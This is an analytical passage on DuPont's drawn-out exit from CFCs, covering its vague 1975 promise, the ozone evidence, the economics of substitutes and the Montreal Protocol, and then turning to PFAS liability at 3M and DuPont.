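DuPont took an interest in the question before Molina and Rowland did. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, the wider family to which CFCs belong, and wrote that it would be "prudent" to investigate their effects. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 companies then set up a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories. The paper also reports that after 1974 manufacturers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science, and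 that the industry privately worked to discourage federal funding for research likely to find fault with CFCs.

DuPont made its promise in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that they caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a second version from the same year, in which DuPont would stop "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

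This is a conditional promise, a public statement that a firm will stop if a specified kind of evidence appears. But DuPont barely specified the evidence. It did not say whether a forecast could count or only a measurement, or how much ozone had to disappear. One version of the promise covers harm to the environment, and the other covers only harm to health. DuPont did not name anyone in either version to judge whether the evidence was reputable, so in practice DuPont would decide.

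The US government set a more precise condition than DuPont did. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs if a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, confirmed the task force's own assessment. DuPont could have promised to accept the Academy's findings too. Instead, it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties, and warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its promise to stop later must have made that request sound more reasonable.

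Greenpeace's case study also reports that DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" two weeks after the advertisement. The remark seems out of character, because Maxwell and Briscoe describe the chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who considered public resistance to environmental laws counterproductive. If he did say it, he had already made up his mind, even though he had the most influence over what counted as reputable evidence.

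### Forecasts that went up and down

By 1979 DuPont was saying that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected" and that all the figures came from uncertain projections. This was accurate, but a convincing forecast might have counted as "reputable evidence" under the company's 1975 advertisement, and DuPont now seemed to require a detected loss.

The Academy then forecast an ozone loss of about 16%. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its restrictions from spray cans to other uses, and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Two further Academy reports, in 1982 and 1983, cut the forecast to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The company later said this was because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were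 available.

DuPont had a fair point about the forecasts. An estimate that falls by three-quarters or more within a few years is a weak basis for closing factories or for dismissing the risk. But the company relied on the models much more readily once their estimates were low. As late as September 1986, it cited computer simulations that predicted no significant change in total ozone for several decades.

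In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Forecasters' models had projected a gradual decline over many decades, not one this fast or deep. The British team blamed CFCs but, as Andersen and colleagues note, had no proof of the cause. Other scientists thought natural shifts in air circulation could explain the ozone hole.

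The explanation, which nobody had yet shown in 1985, lay in the gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974. During the Antarctic winter, parts of the stratosphere fall below –90 °C and thin clouds form. On the surface of the cloud particles, harmless chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring. The clouds also take up nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

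### DuPont changes its position in 1986

In June 1986 Joseph Steed, environmental manager of the DuPont division that made CFCs, and Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, reviewed the science again. They used models much like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report and allowed for growth in CFC production, which was rising again. In almost every scenario, growth led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that the world should hold production at its existing level.

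That September, DuPont published a position statement. The company still saw "no immediate hazard" from current emissions, and noted that measurements had shown no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. But it now thought that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades, and that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It therefore called for an international agreement to limit emissions. DuPont now saw a reason to act, at least against further growth, in much the same uncertainty that it had treated in the 1970s as a reason to wait for more research.

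No measurement had forced this change. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and DuPont was still looking at the global ozone total. Politics clearly mattered, since EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. Maxwell and Briscoe add a commercial motive, since a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes.

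### The flights of 1987 and a letter to three senators

In August and September 1987, two research aircraft flew 25 missions over Antarctica. One carried a Harvard instrument into the ozone hole to measure chlorine monoxide, the compound that chlorine forms each time it destroys an ozone molecule. *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (Zurer, 1988) reports concentrations about 500 times the normal level. During the 16 September flight, ozone fell sharply as the aircraft entered the region where chlorine monoxide was high. By chance, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, the same day.

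These results persuaded most of the scientists who had favoured a natural explanation. Zurer adds that, in retrospect, an expedition in 1986 had already gathered all the key data. The argument about the cause therefore lasted about a year longer than the evidence required. Since atmospheric scientists who sold no CFCs took that long to change their minds, some of DuPont's caution was probably ordinary scientific doubt rather than an effort to protect its sales.

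DuPont's caution was harder to excuse by February 1988. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked the company that month to stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, by then chairman, refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

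Heckert was right about most of the world, for which nobody had yet published a reliable measurement of ozone loss. His argument was weak for Antarctica, where scientists had spent the autumn confirming that chlorine was the main cause of the loss. His letter also made the test stricter by requiring scientists to detect a loss and also measure how much of it CFCs had caused.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

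Eleven days later, on 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel published its main findings. NASA and other bodies had formed the panel in October 1986. More than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all existing ozone measurements from satellites and ground stations, and allowed for natural cycles such as changes in the sun's activity.

The Ozone Trends Panel found that from 1969 to 1986 ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between the latitudes of Cairo and northern Scandinavia. In winter the loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0%. The panel wrote that the changes "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, primarily CFCs. It also rejected earlier claims, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone each year, because they relied on wrong assumptions about how part of the satellite instrument wore out in space.

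The loss of 1.7% to 3.0% was close to the 2% to 4% that the Academy had forecast in 1982 and 1983, when DuPont dropped its research on substitutes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the forecast was for the distant future and the measured loss covered only part of the globe. But the loss over Europe and North America had already happened, and in winter it was larger than the models could explain. Because CFCs last so long, the loss was also bound to grow under a mere freeze. An official of the United Nations Environment Program told Zurer that even under the new treaty, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double, from about 3 parts per billion to 6 or 7.

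McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Before DuPont hired him in 1983, he studied ozone at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. Rowland, whose theory the industry had attacked, was also on the panel and worked on the same report.

This mattered because the findings depended on judgements that outsiders could dispute. The panel had thrown out data from some ground stations and corrected data from others. Zurer reports that Wayne Evans of Canada's atmospheric environment service later called the changes "scientifically unacceptable". A company that wanted to delay could have spent a year on such objections. But McFarland knew how the panel had worked, and he and Steed recommended curtailing production as soon as the report came out. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and DuPont announced on 24 March that it would phase out CFCs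 completely. DuPont heard about ozone from its own employee, whereas Grünenthal had heard about thalidomide from a paediatrician whom its representatives would not rule out suing.

McFarland's membership of the panel also raises the question of what Heckert knew when he wrote his letter. The panel had been working for more than a year, so McFarland must have had some idea of its results by 4 March. He may have kept them confidential until publication, which would fit the timing of his recommendation. Otherwise, Heckert either wrote to the senators without asking McFarland, the only person at DuPont who could have told him about the results, or knew about them and refused anyway.

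### Did DuPont keep its promise?

Speaking for DuPont, McFarland (2007) told a congressional committee in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* that the company had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" because of the panel's report, over two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. The dates support this account. On 4 March, DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs, and 20 days later the company changed course. The Senate also approved the treaty in that time, but DuPont already supported the treaty, which required only a 50% cut.

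Critics see a company that kept changing the test until it ran out of tests. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case, refers to "nearly two decades of tergiversation", which is an exaggeration, since fewer than 14 years had passed since the article in *Nature*. But the promise was vague enough for the evidence to have met it on several different dates:

| What "reputable evidence" could have meant | When it existed |
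|---|---|
| A forecast of a large loss by a respected scientific body | By 1980, but scientists cut the forecast in 1982 |
| A measured loss anywhere | 1985 |
| A measured loss with chlorine as the proven main cause | Autumn 1987, for Antarctica |
| A measured loss over populated regions | March 1988 |
| Proof of how much of that loss CFCs had caused | Not by March 1988 |

DuPont let three of these dates pass without giving up CFCs, two of them after it had begun to insist on measurements. When it did give them up, it did so without the proof that Heckert had asked for, since the panel's wording left open how much of the northern loss was due to CFCs. Governments had agreed to halve CFCs on evidence that DuPont did not consider good enough for giving them up. Benedick (2005), who negotiated the treaty for the United States, testified that at the time of the talks, 30 years of measurements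 had shown no statistically meaningful loss over middle latitudes.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made the decision in 1986, when it turned to substitutes, and that the panel only sped it up. A manager at its British rival ICI said in 1988 that it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. An earlier decision would explain why DuPont's managers needed less than a week to decide. One DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week, but they had no need to if they had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier.

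It does not explain Heckert's letter very well, since a company that has decided to stop has little reason to refuse. DuPont had most likely decided to leave CFCs slowly. Maxwell and Briscoe report that during the treaty talks its officials wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, which would have ended between about 2007 and 2017. Glas writes in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that after the panel's report, the company aimed for the turn of the century. On these figures, the panel brought the end forward by at least seven years. The effect may be smaller, because governments agreed in 1990 to require a full phase-out by 2000, although they based that decision partly on the panel's findings and DuPont's announcement.

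The panel's report therefore determined when DuPont would leave CFCs, but probably not whether it would. The explanation for the exit itself lies in 1986, when safety evidence was one cause among several. The promise seems to have had little effect. The senators could quote it, and Heckert felt obliged to reaffirm it, but for almost 13 years it never made DuPont do anything the company did not already favour.

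DuPont had also not said what stopping would involve. It gave no timetable in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, and its officials said that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away. A reader of the 1975 advertisement might reasonably have expected production to end within months of the evidence, rather than up to 12 years later.

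### Setting the threshold in advance

A clearer promise would have specified who would judge the evidence and how much ozone loss would make DuPont stop, but choosing that amount would have been difficult. If DuPont had promised to stop once the Academy forecast a loss of more than 5%, it would have had to begin closing plants around 1980. Two years later, the Academy would have lowered its forecast below the threshold, and shareholders would have been furious. Yet stopping in 1980 would have been the right decision, because the reassuring forecasts came from models that failed to predict the ozone hole.

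Acting only on measured harm avoids false alarms of this kind, but it guarantees some damage, and damage from CFCs lasts for generations. In 1972 the world made about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs. At that rate, factories would have made roughly 10 million tonnes between DuPont's promise and the phase-out announcement, about two and a half times as much as the atmosphere held in 1974. The journalist Eugene Linden wrote in the early 1990s that action might have come too late, as measured ozone losses kept exceeding predictions. That now looks too pessimistic, but recovery is slow. Andersen and colleagues expect ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to pre-1980 levels only around the middle of this century.

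DuPont could not have prevented most of this alone. It had just under a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, and if it had stopped in 1975, its competitors could have supplied many of its customers.

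## Substitutes, profits and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont put a much smaller share of its sales at risk by leaving CFCs than Merck did by withdrawing Vioxx. The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If that figure covers the whole world, and DuPont's share of sales matched its share of capacity, the company sold somewhat over $600 million of CFCs a year. That would be about 2% of its total sales of roughly $30 billion, whereas Vioxx had brought in about a ninth of Merck's. DuPont also planned to phase out CFCs over about a decade and sell its customers substitutes during that time.

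### Flat prices and idle plants

CFCs were a good business until the mid-1970s. Demand was growing, and DuPont's size gave it lower costs than its rivals. Then American makers of spray cans gave up CFCs under pressure from consumers, and the US ban of 1978 confirmed the loss. Maxwell and Briscoe report that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk and that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market. The manufacturers now had more factories than they needed. Large customers could demand discounts, and the price of CFCs stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont cut its costs, but not by enough to restore its old margins.

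Maxwell and Briscoe call the CFC business only marginally profitable by the mid-1980s. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, a stock analyst says that DuPont's CFC profits were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. Both can be true if profits were low to begin with. Governments spent 1987 negotiating a limit on supply, which may help explain the increase, since customers who expect a shortage will accept higher prices.

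The EPA projected that the treaty and the resulting shortages would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) considered auctions and fees as ways to ration CFCs, but the agency gave the existing producers free quotas, which let them keep the gain from higher prices. DuPont had more than half of American capacity, so a proportional share would have been over $3.5 billion, or more than five years of its CFC sales. This was a forecast, and DuPont said it would spend most of the extra profit on research into substitutes. Still, the company could expect to earn more from CFCs while phasing them out than it had when its production was unrestricted. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to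 Become a Rule Maker*.

### What the substitutes could earn

Two estimates of what substitutes would cost differ, partly because one concerns the selling price and the other the cost of production. Maxwell and Briscoe report that companies expected to sell substitutes at 5 to 10 times the cost of the two most common CFCs. Andersen and colleagues cite a team of experts from five countries, assembled by the EPA in 1987, who put the cost of making them at only 3 to 5 times that of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If both estimates were right, the gap between them was profit. With CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, a substitute would have cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make and sold for $7.50 to $15.

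Buyers could afford such prices because the CFCs in a refrigerator or an air conditioner were a small part of its cost. But they would not pay them voluntarily while CFCs were still on sale. A law that took CFCs off the market created demand for the more expensive substitutes. Fewer companies would sell these than had sold CFCs, since each new chemical needed difficult engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

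A higher price does not guarantee higher revenue, because some customers will do without the product. The table shows revenue from a substitute as a percentage of the old CFC revenue, depending on the substitute's price and how much of the old tonnage it replaces.

| Share of old tonnage replaced | 3 times the CFC price | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120% | 200% | 400% |
| 15% | 45% | 75% | 150% |

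The first row shows the most optimistic version of DuPont's plan. The company hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. The second row is closer to what happened. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to other fluorine-based chemicals. Uses are not the same as tonnes, so the comparison is rough. DuPont could therefore reasonably expect a larger business when it made its decision, though the market turned out much smaller than it had planned for.

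DuPont was also taking a technical risk. In 1988, its main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioning, a chlorine-free compound called 134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests. Joseph Steed, the environmental manager, told the Los Angeles Times that a promising replacement for a solvent used in electronics had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If 134a had failed too, a rival with a better compound could have taken DuPont's customers.

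### "Not one time that week"

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that regulation turned a mature, marginal business into a more profitable one, and that DuPont supported an international limit because it expected this. Testimony from the official Dwight Bedsole counts against this. He told Congress that "not one time that week" did anyone discuss the financial effect.

Bedsole's testimony is direct evidence, but it comes from an interested witness and covers only one week. Even if managers did not discuss profits as such, they had commercial reasons to move quickly. DuPont's head of external affairs, Malloy, argued at the time that other producers would announce their exit first if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. Managers also knew that the Ozone Trends Panel's findings would soon lead governments to tighten the rules.

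Maxwell and Briscoe have good evidence that DuPont had an incentive. They had the price data and spoke to company officials, who were apparently open about having understood the commercial implications, though they denied that expiring patents played any part. Maxwell and Briscoe have weaker evidence that the incentive caused the decision. They do not cite a profit forecast from 1986, which would come closest to settling the matter, and a company can profit from a decision it made for other reasons.

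According to their account, European producers had the same long-term economic interests as DuPont, yet those producers resisted limits on CFCs. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough, ICI, one of those producers, should have wanted the treaty too. DuPont probably would not have given up CFCs without that prospect, so substitutes were a decisive cause. But something else must explain why it moved before the Europeans.

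### What went against DuPont

DuPont's first setback came from the electronics industry, which cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. The solvent was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and the company meant to develop a replacement that customers could use in the same machines. Electronics firms did not wait for it and either switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large firm explained that CFCs were going to end sooner or later and that "we would be better off moving at our own pace".

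Congress then took part of the profit from the shortage. It taxed CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram, which was roughly twice what a kilogram had sold for in 1987. (Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but Congress passed the tax in a budget act the year before.)

Some of the substitutes were also harmful. HCFCs damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. DuPont argued, reasonably, that the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in substitutes, and that refrigerator makers would then use CFCs for longer. Congress nevertheless set limits in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. The next generation of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as 134a, contain no chlorine but are strong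 greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too, which DuPont also supported.

Maxwell and Briscoe also count America's faster timetable among the measures that hurt DuPont, which is odd because they report that its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable in 1991. President George H. W. Bush then moved the end of American production from 2000 to 1995. An early end could hurt customers with old equipment while helping a company that had substitutes to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe give no profit figures for the substitutes, so it is unclear whether DuPont gained overall.

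### Why one producer could not end CFCs

CFCs were costly to transport relative to their price, so companies made them close to where they sold them. If DuPont had stopped alone, the other four American producers would therefore have been the most likely to take over its customers. The industry had spare capacity after losing the spray-can market and could have increased output without building anything. Even in 1988, an official of the air-conditioning industry's trade association told The Christian Science Monitor that he expected some companies to keep making CFCs and fill the gap DuPont left.

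In a simplified example, producers A and B are in two countries with equally large markets, and each sells CFCs in both. Each makes a profit of $50 million a year, half of it abroad. If only A switches to a substitute, most of its customers buy B's cheaper CFCs instead, so A makes $10 million and B makes $80 million. If both switch, neither can undercut the other, and each makes $60 million from the more expensive product. The table gives A's profit first, in millions of dollars.

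| | B keeps making CFCs | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps making CFCs | 50, 50 | 80, 10 |
| A switches | 10, 80 | 60, 60 |

A earns more by continuing to make CFCs, whatever B does. If B continues, A earns $50 million a year by continuing and $10 million by switching. If B switches, A earns $80 million by continuing and $60 million by switching. The same is true for B, so both continue and earn $50 million, though each would earn $60 million if both switched. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions at one company would not help much, because if A switched alone, it would give up $40 million a year and most of its customers would still use CFCs.

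Suppose the two countries can join a treaty. A member's producer must switch to the substitute, and members may not trade CFCs, or goods containing them, with non-members. If only one country joins, each producer loses its foreign customers but has its home market to itself. If prices stay the same, the CFC maker then earns 50 and the substitute maker earns 60.

| | B's country stays out | B's country joins |
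|---|---|---|
| A's country stays out | 50, 50 | 50, 60 |
| A's country joins | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |

With the trade bar, each producer does better if its country joins the treaty, whatever the other country does. A producer that keeps making CFCs can no longer take the other's customers, so its profit falls from $80 million to $50 million. But the bar is not enough without a good substitute. If switching brought in only $40 million, a producer would still do better with its country outside the treaty, where it would make $50 million.

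The example leaves out a great deal, including skin cancer and the buyers who pay the higher prices. It also assumes that both producers can make the substitute. A producer that couldn't make it would lose its $50 million if its country joined, and that country would want compensation. Several developing countries were in roughly this position.

### The American lawsuit and the European producers

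In 1980 the EPA formally found that CFCs from refrigerators, air conditioners and other products endangered public health. Under the Clean Air Act, this finding obliged the agency to act, but the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, did not. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview with its lawyer David Doniger, the EPA eventually settled and agreed to decide by 1986 whether to regulate American production. The agency did not propose its rule until December 1987, three months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. But it could no longer ignore the question, which gave DuPont a good reason to take the threat of domestic rules seriously.

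A ban in the United States alone would have put DuPont in the worst position in the first table, where one producer switches and the other takes its customers. Something similar had already happened after 1978, when American producers lost the spray-can market at home and European producers kept theirs. Doniger says the Reagan administration understood that without a treaty, American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

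The threat could have changed DuPont's decision even if the company had doubts about substitutes. Suppose it expected to earn only 40 from them under a treaty. With no threat, it would oppose the treaty and keep earning 50. If opposing the treaty leads to an American-only ban with probability p, DuPont's expected profit from opposing it is 10p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 40p, which is below 40 when p is above a quarter. Steed thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, which implies a probability far above a quarter.

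European producers faced no such threat. Their governments had mostly rejected restrictions on spray cans, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France still sold CFCs for them and had more to lose from a limit. When DuPont came out in favour of a limit in 1986, European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only if it allowed some growth. Andersen and colleagues report that the European spray-can industry denied that alternatives existed, although European spray cans sold in the United States had contained no CFCs since the ban there. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that the terms would not favour European producers.

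This comparison is the best evidence that the threat of regulation was a decisive cause, since the Europeans had access to the same science and expected a similar market for substitutes. The comparison is imperfect because European producers also had spray-can sales to protect. DuPont's own history also suggests that regulation mattered. It worked on substitutes while the EPA was threatening to regulate, stopped when the threat receded, and started again when it returned. But the scientific forecasts became less and then more alarming over the same years, so this history can't separate the effect of regulation from that of the science. DuPont would probably have accepted a limit at some point, but not as early as 1986 without the prospect of American rules.

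In NRDC's less flattering account, the chemical industry was still fighting a phase-out during the treaty talks and found an ally in Donald Hodel, a member of Reagan's cabinet. Hodel favoured a "personal protection plan" instead of a treaty. NRDC told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and Doniger says the resulting ridicule ended most of the resistance. This is a plaintiff's recollection, but it need not contradict Maxwell and Briscoe, because in 1986 DuPont wanted a limit on growth and opposed a rapid phase-out.

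### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required members to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in stages, by 50% by the end of the century. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years to comply. The treaty would take effect only after 11 countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a country that ratified early did not risk making the cuts alone. By August 1988 only the United States, Mexico and several smaller countries had ratified it, but the treaty took effect in January 1989.

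Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Andersen and colleagues give two reasons why this had such a quick effect. Almost all the countries that made CFCs had signed, so there were few sellers outside the treaty. And many factories in developing countries that used CFCs belonged to multinational companies based in member countries, or made goods for export to rich countries. These factories would lose either their supplies or their customers if their country stayed outside the treaty.

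The treaty also created a way to judge the evidence, which DuPont's 1975 promise had lacked. In 1988 the head of the United Nations Environment Programme set up four expert panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, whose findings governments could not censor. The technology panel included people from industry and the armed forces, mostly from organisations that were already trying to give up CFCs. They knew which substitutes worked, and they had less reason to exaggerate the difficulties of switching because their employers had already committed to it.

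A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, but governments could strengthen the treaty without negotiating a new one. Members can use an "adjustment" to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds every member without further ratification. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. Between 1990 and 2016, governments made six sets of adjustments and five amendments. The London meeting of 1990 replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, an amendment in Copenhagen in 1992 added HCFCs, and one in Kigali in 2016 added HFCs.

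The London meeting also dealt with developing countries, which had the most to lose. Rich countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and developing countries argued that they should not have to pay to solve a problem they had not caused. Their consumption was growing fast enough to undermine the treaty if they stayed out, so rich countries created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching for countries that use less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person. Developing countries also wanted access to the technology, but the meeting rejected compulsory licensing. That decision protected DuPont and the few other companies able to make the substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

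### Illegal CFC-11 and the state of the ozone layer

Every country in the United Nations had ratified the Protocol by 2009. According to Andersen and colleagues, 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances had been phased out by 2017, and the Ozone Secretariat now gives a figure of 99.5%.

The largest known violation involved CFC-11, once common in insulating foam. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its decline in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then spoke to Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at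 least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

China was a member of the treaty, so the trade bar did not stop this. The treaty had changed the incentives of governments and large producers, but a small foam factory could still save money by using the banned chemical if nobody noticed. After the discovery, Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

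Scientists could locate the source only because monitoring stations were nearby, and many regions have none. In November 2026 members discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also had to explain why measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, are higher than countries report.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the official 2022 assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment should appear at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000,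 measured against the level before the ozone hole.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to unusual weather and estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had remained at their 2000 levels.

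One remaining source of emissions is legal because the treaty lets chemical companies use CFCs and related substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. The 2022 assessment found larger leaks than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay ozone recovery by up to a decade. The treaty's members considered the issue in November 2025 and postponed a decision.

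## Liability: 3M's two exits from PFAS

The Montreal Protocol bound nearly every producer of CFCs at once. No treaty covered PFAS, another family of fluorine chemicals, when the American company 3M decided to give some of them up in 2000, and US regulators had little power to ban a chemical already on sale. 3M also faced the threat of lawsuits. In theory, liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others, so a product that does more damage than it earns is no longer worth selling. But liability can only lead a firm to stop selling a product if its managers expect to have to pay. Grünenthal and Merck both agreed their settlements after they had stopped selling thalidomide and Vioxx.

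### What the firm compares

Shapira and Zingales, in a study of pollution by DuPont, write the firm's choice as an inequality. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, also count lost reputation. Without that term, and with the delay written out, a firm that cares only about money continues as long as

B > p × D / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the profit the firm expects from continuing, in today's money, and p is the probability that it will have to pay damages. D is the amount of those damages, t is the delay in years before the firm pays them, and r is the yearly return it can earn on its money in the meantime. D should include only the damages that continuing would add, because closing a factory this year does not cancel a claim for last year's pollution.

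Suppose continuing is worth $200 million, the damages would be $1 billion, and r is 10%.

| Years until the firm pays | Damages in today's money | Stopping pays if the chance of paying is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000m | 20% |
| 5 | $621m | 32% |
| 10 | $386m | 52% |
| 15 | $239m | 84% |
| 20 | $149m | Never |
| 30 | $57m | Never |

With a 20-year delay, the firm does better by continuing even if it is certain to pay, because it can set aside $149 million now and let it grow to the $1 billion it will owe. The managers face even less risk than the firm. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time DuPont's pollution became news, the people responsible in the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

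### DuPont's incinerator

DuPont bought the chemical PFOA from 3M and used it to make Teflon in West Virginia. In 1984 DuPont learned that PFOA had reached the tap water of nearby communities. Executives met that May to decide whether to give up PFOA, build an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

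The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in 1984 money. DuPont's known fines and settlements between 1997 and 2017 came to a little over $1.1 billion, but discounted at 9.8%, they were worth only about $100 million in 1984. So the incinerator was a good investment only if managers put the chance of having to pay them above 19%.

Shapira and Zingales think the managers put the probability lower, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events. Among them, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case of a farmer whose cattle were dying, and West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because any particular route to a verdict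 seems improbable afterwards, and DuPont had to worry about every route. Its staff had called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". However, the 19% threshold assumes that an incinerator would have prevented every claim, and it would be higher if it allowed for the PFOA DuPont had been releasing since 1951.

Liability was even less likely to make DuPont give up PFOA altogether. Shapira and Zingales value the profits from continuing at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money, 11 times the damages, so even certain punishment would not have made it stop. Their deliberately low estimate of the cost to local people's health is $369 million. If DuPont had been certain it would have to pay that amount immediately, it would have built the incinerator and kept making Teflon with PFOA.

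### Illness without a provable cause

In an American product liability case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim of injury is more likely than not to be true (Higgins, 2003, *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*). For a common disease, this can be impossible even if the product has injured many people. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people get a certain cancer without exposure to a chemical, and 15 in 10,000 get it with exposure. The chemical then caused a third of the cancers among the exposed people, but nobody can tell which ones. Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the chemical was the cause, so a court that applied the rule strictly would not compensate any of the 15.

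Harm from PFAS is especially hard to prove. The chemicals hardly break down, and almost everyone has some in their blood, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) adds that a patient's level may have fallen by the time of diagnosis. The West Virginia plaintiffs overcame these problems by spending settlement money on research. Their lawyers offered residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 people took part. In 2012 an independent panel linked PFOA to six diseases, and in 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 claims for $670 million.

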